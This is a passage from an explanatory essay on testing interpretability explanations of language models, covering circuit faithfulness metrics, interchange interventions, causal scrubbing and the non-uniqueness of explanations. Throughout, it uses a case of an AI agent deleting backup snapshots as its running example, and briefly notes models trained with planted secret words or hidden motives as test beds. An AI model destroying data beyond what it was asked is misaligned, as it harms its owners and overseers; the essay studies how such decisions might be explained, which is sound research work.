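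### Keeping the circuit and removing it

*Sufficiency* measures how much of the behaviour remains when an experimenter keeps the circuit and replaces the activations of everything else. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much disappears when the experimenter replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. Let $F$ be the average score difference between the right and wrong answers, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, $M \setminus C$ the model without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. Then

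$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Many papers call the sufficiency score "faithfulness", although it tests only one part of what makes an explanation faithful.

The 26 heads alone gave a score difference of 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56 (Wang and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline). A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score difference, so the less complete explanation did better on this test.

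They therefore added a test of *completeness*. If the circuit really contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads $K$ from both should have the same effect on both:

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every set } K \text{ of heads in } C$$

The simpler circuit fails when $K$ is the group of Name Movers, because the whole model still has backup heads and the circuit doesn't. The 26-head circuit passed for ten random sets and for each group of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the entire effect. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them. So even this very detailed explanation is incomplete, and the more obvious tests didn't reveal that.

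A circuit can also contain parts that do nothing. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed some of the 26 heads and looked for a situation in which each remaining head mattered. They found one for every head, in which it changed the result by at least 1% of the original score difference.

### Six heads, 100% and 22%

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), a much smaller circuit for the same task got very different scores on the two measures. Mahale used 50 sentences and made a second version of each with the names swapped, which reversed the model's preference. Copying one head's activation from the original run into the swapped run moved the preference part of the way back. The strongest head closed 17.4% of the gap, and the separate effects of the six strongest added up to 61.4%. These six heads scored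 100% on sufficiency and 22% on comprehensiveness.

Backup components can produce this combination. Suppose the main heads add 3.00 to the score of "Mary", and the backup heads add 2.34 only when the main heads are removed. Keeping only the main heads gives 3.00, so sufficiency is 100%. Removing only the main heads leaves 2.34, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 2.34/3.00 = 22%, even though removing the backup heads as well would leave 0.

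Mahale's own numbers don't establish that this happened. The sufficiency score adds up the contributions of the six heads instead of running the model with only those heads. It was also 100% with no variation across the 50 sentences, which suggests a cap. Six heads picked at random scored higher on comprehensiveness:

| Six heads chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 100% | 22.0% |
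| Attention | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| Random choice | 46.7% | 28.8% |

Wang and colleagues provide the better evidence for backups. When they removed all three Name Movers, which are among Mahale's six heads, the score difference fell by only 5%. They found eight other heads that had taken over their function. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

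Mahale also had a language model turn the results into sentences, for example, that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because a certain head gives "Mary" 66.5% of its attention. These sentences scored 99% for quality. The score is based on whether a sentence mentions the heads, the percentages and both names, so a false sentence with the same details would have scored just as well.

### Stopping the backups from responding

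Philosophers know this problem from a story about two children. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. To show that her throw caused the break, one can ask what would have happened if she hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to GPT-2. They replace some heads while holding some later components at their values from the original run, so they can't compensate for the change. They average over many choices of which components to hold, because nobody knows the right choice in advance.

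| Group replaced | Effect when later parts can respond | Effect when some later parts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary patching makes the backup heads look five times as important as the heads they back up. Holding later parts of the model fixed reverses the order, but the backups still have an effect of 0.60, so they are apparently active in a normal run. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that four of the eight backups behave much like Name Movers even when no heads have been removed.

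Which version to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what produced an answer should hold the later parts fixed, because a backup that did little in the original run isn't part of the explanation. An engineer who hopes to fix a fault by removing a component should let everything respond, because the backup will take over in practice too.

Comprehensiveness can also be misleadingly high, because removing heads that the model needs for almost everything destroys the behaviour being explained along with many others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same heads while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage to those tasks from the score.

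### Swapping one variable between two runs

Keeping or removing a component shows that it matters but not what it represents. An *interchange intervention* tests what a component represents by using activation patching. The experimenter patches one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap in the algorithm that the explanation describes, and compares the two outputs.

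*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses the school method of addition as an example. The variable is the carry, which is 1 or 0. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 the carry is 0, and using that 0 in 17 + 25 gives 32. The experimenter then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also outputs 32, that supports the explanation.

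*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. In this table, the network's answers are invented:

| Base | Source | Carry in source | Expected answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 31 + 42 | 18 + 25 | 1 | 83 | 83 |
| 26 + 38 | 12 + 51 | 0 | 54 | 64 |
| 54 + 19 | 29 + 46 | 1 | 73 | 73 |

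The network agrees in three of the four cases, so the IIA is 75%. The pair with 54 + 19 is a poor test because both sums carry, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Mueller and colleagues therefore made sure that at least half of their pairs were ones where the swap should change the answer.

In this test, the best location they found for a carry variable had an IIA of 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in the smaller Gemma-2 2B. They regard the 44% as chance. They conclude that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form their methods can't find. The first possibility is plausible, because traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku show that it adds without carrying. By contrast, the models seem to represent which position holds the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The best IIA for that variable was above 90% in all three models tested.

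*Causal abstraction* is the relation between network and algorithm that these swaps are meant to detect. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

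$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. For 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, both should give 32. IIA estimates how often the two answers agree.

The definition lets an explanation ignore parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues build a network of 13 units that implements a logic circuit with seven variables. Each of the circuit's two intermediate variables corresponds to a pair of units and is 1 when the two units are equal. Four other units correspond to nothing in the circuit, although the network can't produce its output without them.

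Interchange interventions can reveal a path that is missing from an explanation even when the explanation passes a keep-only test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. B alone is enough to produce the right output, so an explanation that leaves out A passes the keep-only test. But if the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to its value from a run where the input was 1, the output becomes 1, while the explanation predicts 0.

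Wang and colleagues used similar swaps to find out whether the heads in GPT-2 that detect the repetition pass on which name occurred twice or where it first appeared. Patching in these heads' activations from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the signal about position had at least 88% of that effect, so these heads mainly pass on the name's location.

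### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks whether the answer changes as expected. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) keeps the variables the same and replaces as much of the rest as the explanation allows. It is the most demanding of these tests because it checks everything the explanation claims is irrelevant.

Suppose an explanation of 17 + 25 claims that part P of the network holds only the carry, part Q only the last digit of the answer, and part R only the sum of the tens digits. The experimenter takes each part's activation from another sum chosen at random, as long as the variable has the same value there:

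- P from 38 + 46, which also carries
- Q from 51 + 31, which also ends in 2
- R from 14 + 23, where the tens digits also add up to 3

All other activations come from unrelated sums. The procedure starts at the output and repeats these replacements at each earlier step. If the explanation is right, the network still answers 42. But suppose P also holds the exact sum of the last digits, and later layers use it. P then supplies 14, from 8 + 6, while Q supplies a last digit of 2, and the conflict can cause mistakes. The usual score is

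$$\text{recovered} = \frac{F(\text{scrubbed}) - F(\text{random})}{F(M) - F(\text{random})}$$

where $F(\text{random})$ is the score when every activation comes from an unrelated input.

An explanation can still pass by claiming too little. One that counts every detail of every activation as important leaves the experimenter nothing to replace, so it scores 100%. A high score is impressive only if the explanation is also short.

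### How the tester's choices affect the score

All of these tests replace activations, and the results depend on what replaces them. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved that information and made the heads that detect repetition look unimportant.

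*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit using different testing choices. Scores were systematically lower with activations from individual three-name sentences instead of the average, and higher when the average covered more sentences. Scores also depended on whether the tester replaced whole heads or only the connections between them. Some combinations of these choices produced scores above 100% or below 0%, which would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit. A score can exceed 100% because a circuit without the Negative Name Movers can prefer the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

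Mueller and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of these effects. Their main measure takes the gap between a circuit's sufficiency and 100%, and averages it over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. They ran one fast search method, attribution patching, on GPT-2's two-name task in several ways:

| What the search scored | What it used as a replacement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Activations from a contrasting prompt | 0.03 |
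| Connections | Average activations | 0.29 |
| Whole components | Activations from a contrasting prompt | 0.38 |
| Random scores for connections | – | 0.75 |

Part of the difference comes from the final test, which itself used contrasting prompts and counted a whole component as all of its outgoing connections. But a reader who saw only one of these numbers could judge the same method excellent or mediocre, depending on which number it was. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of search methods.

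The choice of prompts also affects the score. Swapping Mary and John in the contrasting prompt shows how the model chooses between them, while replacing one of them with a random name shows how the model prefers a name in the sentence to one that isn't there. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from one version of the two-name task on other versions, such as those with a third person or in the passive voice, and the scores often changed a lot.

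### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Setting a head to zero can do this, because later parts may rely on its usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. Using an average instead can be just as unnatural. In the toy network with units T, K and N, setting T to its average gave it the value 0.5, although T is only ever 0 or 1.

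Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because each copied value occurred in a real run, but the combination of values may still be impossible. For example, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 produces last digits of 7 and 5 with a carry of 0, which cannot occur in a real sum. A network with a carry variable might respond to this contradiction by recomputing the carry in a later layer, and the test would then fail even though the explanation was right.

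The opposite mistake is also possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that patching a chosen direction in the activations, instead of a whole component, can activate a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, but through a mechanism that played no part in the original answer. Using small interventions and several kinds of replacement makes both mistakes less likely. If three different replacements give the same result, that result probably isn't an artefact of one of them.

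### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they know. For example, Tracr, a tool DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation. However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because the compiler gives each variable its own place in the residual stream.

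InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of networks that are each trained to contain a given circuit. During training, the network is trained to respond to interchange interventions as the circuit would. Mueller and colleagues trained such a network for the two-name task and checked how well each search method ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing should give about 0.5.

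The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection, which measures the effects that faster methods only estimate, scored 0.28, well below guessing. But on GPT-2's version of the task, exact patching had the best result, an average gap of 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when several change together. Either way, a method can find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour and still be bad at finding the right connections.

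A third option is to plant a behaviour through training, such as a secret word or a hidden motive. The resulting model is closer to an ordinary one, and the activation oracles and natural language autoencoders described earlier had some success with such models. But the researchers know only what the model does and why it learned to do it. They don't know which internal steps produce the behaviour, so they can check whether an explanation names the right cause but not whether it gets the mechanism right.

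### Results on the benchmark so far

Most of the benchmark uses ordinary models, up to the size of Llama-3.1 8B, for which there is no known correct mechanism to compare against. This part scores circuits by sufficiency and variables by IIA. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods for finding circuits, entered by three teams. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed direction between examples, but no method was best on both of the benchmark's measures.

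In the search for variables, one team raised the best IIA for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 64% to 79% by letting the search use nonlinear functions of the activations instead of linear directions. The best result for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the search can learn to compute the variable on its own.

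In 2026, the tracing method for neurons from Arora and colleagues had the smallest average gap on three of five tasks with Llama-3.1 and the second smallest on the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues look for sets of heads that matter together instead of scoring heads one at a time. In October they reported that a single untuned run beat a recent competitor's published circuits on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and task specificity.

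Much of this may not carry over to a decision like deleting a folder, because the tasks are short and formulaic, and the results get worse as the tasks become less so. In the original paper, the smallest gap for Llama-3.1 was 0.01 or less for the two-name task and arithmetic, 0.09 for simple multiple-choice questions, 0.11 for easy school science and 0.18 for harder science. The benchmark also leaves out tasks on which a model is right less than 75% of the time, and the tests of variables mostly use only questions it answered correctly, whereas an engineer usually wants an explanation of a mistake. Failure on these tests is a good reason to distrust a method, but success shows only that it can work when the mechanism is fairly simple.

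### Checking one explanation of one decision

A circuit that describes a task on average may not fit a particular case. The comprehensiveness of Mahale's six heads averaged 22%, but it was below 15% for a third of the sentences and above 25% for another third. The model's confidence in its answer did not predict which sentences would score high or low. Explaining a single decision therefore requires running the tests on that decision and on close variants of it.

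For the deleted backups, given access to the weights and the recorded session, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Write down the explanation and its predictions before intervening.** List each variable, its location, the interventions to run, the expected result of each and the smallest effect that will count. Include some interventions that should change nothing. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many of their published findings had failed to replicate.
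2. **Prepare contrasting sessions.** In one, the notes say to keep the snapshots until March. In another they don't mention the folder at all. Everything else stays the same, so the copied activations differ only in what the explanation is about.
3. **Keep the circuit, then remove it.** Run the removal twice, once with later parts free to respond and once with them held fixed. A large difference points to a backup.
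4. **Swap each variable in both directions.** Copying the feature for disposable files from the original session into the March session should make deletion more likely, and the reverse swap should make it less likely.
5. **Scrub the rest.** Replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other sessions, and check that the agent still deletes the folder.
6. **Repeat with other choices.** Use a second kind of replacement and reworded notes, and report all the results, including those that failed.
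7. **Run the same analysis where it should find nothing.** Test random sets of components of the same size, and test networks with random weights.

A 2009 study inspired the last step. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for the ones that succeed by chance.

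*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results for neural networks. Simple classifiers that read the activations of BERT, an older language model, told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers did on copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the words, and reading it from the activations didn't show that the model had computed anything.

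To apply this control, the investigator runs the whole procedure, including the search for an explanation, on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies scores as high, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, $p$ is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the explanation's score is weak evidence that it describes anything the model learned.

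A fully random network would never write a delete command, so it is an easy comparison to beat. Randomising only the layer that the explanation is about gives a harder comparison, and it takes little work because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Even an explanation that passes every step has been tested only on the interventions that someone thought of, whereas a proof would cover them all. A different explanation might also have passed.

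## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

They can, and researchers have counted how many do for very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic problems so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

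They ran every circuit in this network with everything else removed, and 85 always gave the right answer. Then they tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 different readings of a circuit fit its activations.

A hypothetical two-neuron network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Neuron 1 is A + B, neuron 2 is max(0, A + B − 0.5), and the output is 3 times neuron 1 minus 4 times neuron 2.

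| Inputs A and B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels, so reading it as a gate requires choosing which levels count as 1. If the top two levels of neuron 1 and only the top level of neuron 2 count as 1, neuron 1 is an OR gate and neuron 2 is an AND gate. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. The opposite choice makes neuron 1 the AND gate and neuron 2 the OR gate, but the output is still "OR but not AND", so both readings fit all four inputs.

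An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose an experimenter copies neuron 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0), which raises it from 1 to 2. On the first reading, OR was already 1, so the answer should stay 1. On the second, AND goes from 0 to 1, so the answer should become 0. The network's output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, far from 0, so the second reading is wrong.

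These swaps are a stricter test, but more than one explanation still passed. Méloux and colleagues took two different formulas for XOR and searched their network for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They found 159 placements that correctly predicted the result of every swap, including some for each formula.

Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

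These counts are probably too high as a measure of disagreement, since adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces one that counts as a second circuit. But two formulas with different intermediate steps also both passed the tests, and those are clearly different explanations.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. They showed that if the map from activations to an algorithm's variables may be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that does the task. They assume the following:

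1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
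5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The match holds for interventions that copy values from other runs, the kind experimenters normally use. Most of the assumptions are easy for a language model to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In the previous section's swap for the school method of addition, the carry from 30 + 47 goes into 17 + 25, and the expected answer is 32. By the second assumption, the activations at a layer identify the addition problem. The map rewrites them as a new list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the problem. One of these numbers can stand for the carry, because the problem determines whether there is a carry.

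Copying that number from the other run produces a list that never occurs naturally, with one number from 30 + 47 and the rest from 17 + 25. Whoever builds the map can choose which activation this list stands for, and picks one that makes the later layers answer 32. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are enough such activations for every impossible combination of numbers to get its own, so the map stays reversible.

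Here the map performs the carrying in the addition, and the network only supplies an answer that the map selected. The same construction would work for an algorithm that multiplies both numbers by seven, adds them and divides the sum by seven.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. They used the task with two names ("John gave a drink to") and open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though models with random weights can't do the task.

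### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for other methods. Saliency maps can still look convincing after a network's weights are randomised, and separate networks trained to extract features from a model find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.

Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a flexible enough method can recover almost anything the input contained. The comparison with randomised copies from the previous section detects such results. For example, simple classifiers identified parts of speech well from BERT's activations at many layers, but only in the middle layers did they clearly do better than classifiers using the randomised copies' activations.

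But the comparison doesn't help to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the random ones.

### Do different circuits do the same job?

In two studies from 2026, researchers repeatedly searched for circuits in language models and compared the results, since nobody can list every circuit in a model. The studies' conclusions seem to conflict.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the circuit search method and the task the same and changed only the words. The model saw five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words were about equally common in the training data, ranging from rare in one condition to very common in another. A fifth condition, the control, mixed rare and common words. The researchers ran the search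 three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for different conditions shared on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits for the same condition shared just 39%, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search, not the words.

They also had much the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one, such as rare words. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly the full accuracy.

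To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected this difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did the reverse, keeping the model and task the same and changing the analysis. The model was GPT-2 Small and the task was the one with two names. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score a circuit, what to replace activations with, and how large the circuit could be, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met a scoring threshold Mahale had fixed in advance.

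A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, named the early layers, and the next, at 28%, named the late layers. The choice of how to score circuits had the most influence, but agreeing on it would only lower the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

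| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Different circuits compared | 75 | 3,218 |
| Typical overlap of two circuits | 37% to 79%, depending on the model | 4% |
| Connections per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable, because they get different examples right. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two circuits agree with how often they would agree by chance:

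$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples, and kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, and kappa was 0.015.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because circuits that can barely do the task can't show whether good circuits share a mechanism. A third of the 7,561 results were circuits with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. At the worst circuit size, accuracy was 51%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%.

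The larger circuits did much better, with up to 95% accuracy, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was still below 0.05. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits may also agree only about as often as chance would predict. In the four larger models, these circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples, so they would agree 79% to 92% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The measured agreement was 78% to 93%. Two circuits can contain the same main mechanism but fail on different examples because they leave out different minor parts.

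The results are compatible, although the authors interpret them differently. One search method can return different-looking circuits that contain the same mechanism, and different methods can return circuits that also differ in quality. Neither study supports treating one discovered circuit as the mechanism. The most direct test of the disagreement would be to look for a core that the better circuits share, which Mahale didn't do. A repeat on Pythia-160m, which Bayat Makou and colleagues also used, was planned in August 2026.

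### Explanations as estimates

When a poll puts a party at 40%, it also gives a margin of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations in the same way. Researchers would first state which questions an explanation $e$ should answer, such as what the model will output if one head's activation comes from another sentence. They would then measure its average error over those questions:

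$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. If a single explanation has the lowest error, the problem is *identifiable*, meaning that enough evidence would single that explanation out. If several tie, the researchers should report all of them. With limited data they should also report the ones they can't yet rule out, as a range of plausible explanations.

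A realistic margin of error has to include the effects of the analyst's choices as well as the sampling of prompts, which *Dead Salmons* also recommends. Repeating the search on resampled prompts is an easy way to estimate the effect of sampling. A report might then state that one head appeared in 97 out of 100 repeats and another in 52. But Mahale's results suggest that this would miss most of the uncertainty. Requiring everyone to use the same random sample of prompts lowered the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while requiring them to score circuits the same way lowered it by 14 points.

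### Can anything single out one explanation?

An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple maps. The linear maps in their experiments, which could only rotate or reflect the activations, did much better. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a network may not represent everything in a simple linear form. For example, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle. Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task by itself.

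Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without any complicated map, and still found 159 placements. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. In the network from the previous section where units A and B both copy the input, the explanation that uses only A is exactly as simple as the one that uses only B.

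Another response is to prefer explanations that still work on new cases, which is a good defence against a map that works like a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the match broke down. But the test has to be demanding, because the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new cases also can't help with XOR, which has only four inputs, because every surviving explanation gets all four right.

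New interventions can rule out explanations even without new inputs, as the swap did for one reading of the two-neuron network. *Dead Salmons* points out that, if some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, fewer explanations fit it, although going beyond about four functions didn't reduce the number further.

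Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is only one ideal explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation*, and hold that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches it. They draw on an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true.

A network's success on new inputs is a good reason to think it has learned some real structure, but two different descriptions of that structure could both be accurate. Physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Matching the activations at every layer doesn't guarantee a single explanation either, since both readings of the two-neuron network do this and differ only in what counts as a 1. To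 people who think the ideal explanation is unique, *Dead Salmons* replies that researchers would still need evidence to distinguish it from other explanations.

The remaining option is to report only what all the passing explanations have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this works if a connection only has to appear in most of the explanations. In the largest Pythia model, the connections that appeared in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, whereas those in at least three conditions kept nearly all of it. When a network has two complete routes to an answer, one through A and one through B, the explanations may share no parts, even though the network needs at least one of the two.

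Comparing the explanations' predictions can therefore be more useful. Suppose two explanations of why the system deleted the backups both pass the tests but place the decision in different attention heads. If both predict that a clearer notes file would have prevented the deletion, the owner can rely on that without knowing which explanation is right. If they disagree about whether removing one head would prevent it, an engineer should run that experiment before changing the model.

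## Can a system be built so that its explanations can be read off or proved?

Every method so far starts with a finished network and tries to work out what it does. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models wherever they can.

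Rudin objected to fitting a second, simpler model to an opaque one and calling it an explanation. If the second model always agreed with the first, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even a model that matches closely may use different variables. For example, a model that uses race might imitate quite well one that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, because the three are correlated. The "explanation" for a prediction would then be that the person is black. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

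This argument works less well against circuit tracing. A trace of one answer doesn't have to replace the model, and it can leave out details without being false.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
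2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see that the second rule applied, and that with one prior offence it wouldn't have. A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

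An algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin says that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of a fairly small number of meaningful quantities, such as age and prior offences. Credit scoring may be such a case. Rudin therefore considers a law banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. No list of rules can read a notes file and operate a server, so such a law wouldn't affect the agent that deleted the backups.

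### A heart-risk score explained in full

PREDICT, the model that Merry and colleagues explain part by part, estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. It adds up contributions from 12 predictors to get a number $\eta$, then converts that number into a risk:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S_0^{\exp(\eta)}$$

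For women, $S_0$ is 0.9832, which is the chance that a woman of average age (56), blood pressure and cholesterol, with none of the other risk factors, goes five years without an event. Her five-year risk is therefore 1.7%. A second woman is ten years older, smokes and has diabetes, but is otherwise the same.

| Source | Contribution to $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| Ten years above the average age | 0.756 |
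| Current smoker | 0.621 |
| Diabetes | 0.544 |
| Diabetes combined with age | −0.223 |
| Total | 1.698 |

Since $e^{1.698}$ is 5.46, her risk is $1 - 0.9832^{5.46}$, or 8.8%. If she had never smoked, it would be 4.9%. The fourth row is there because diabetes raises the risk by a smaller factor in older people. An explanation that listed age and diabetes but left out how they combine would put her risk at 10.9%.

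Merry and colleagues describe each predictor, then four groups of predictors, then how the groups add up, so their explanation covers both structure and composition. The equation shows what would happen if a variable changed, so no experiment is needed.

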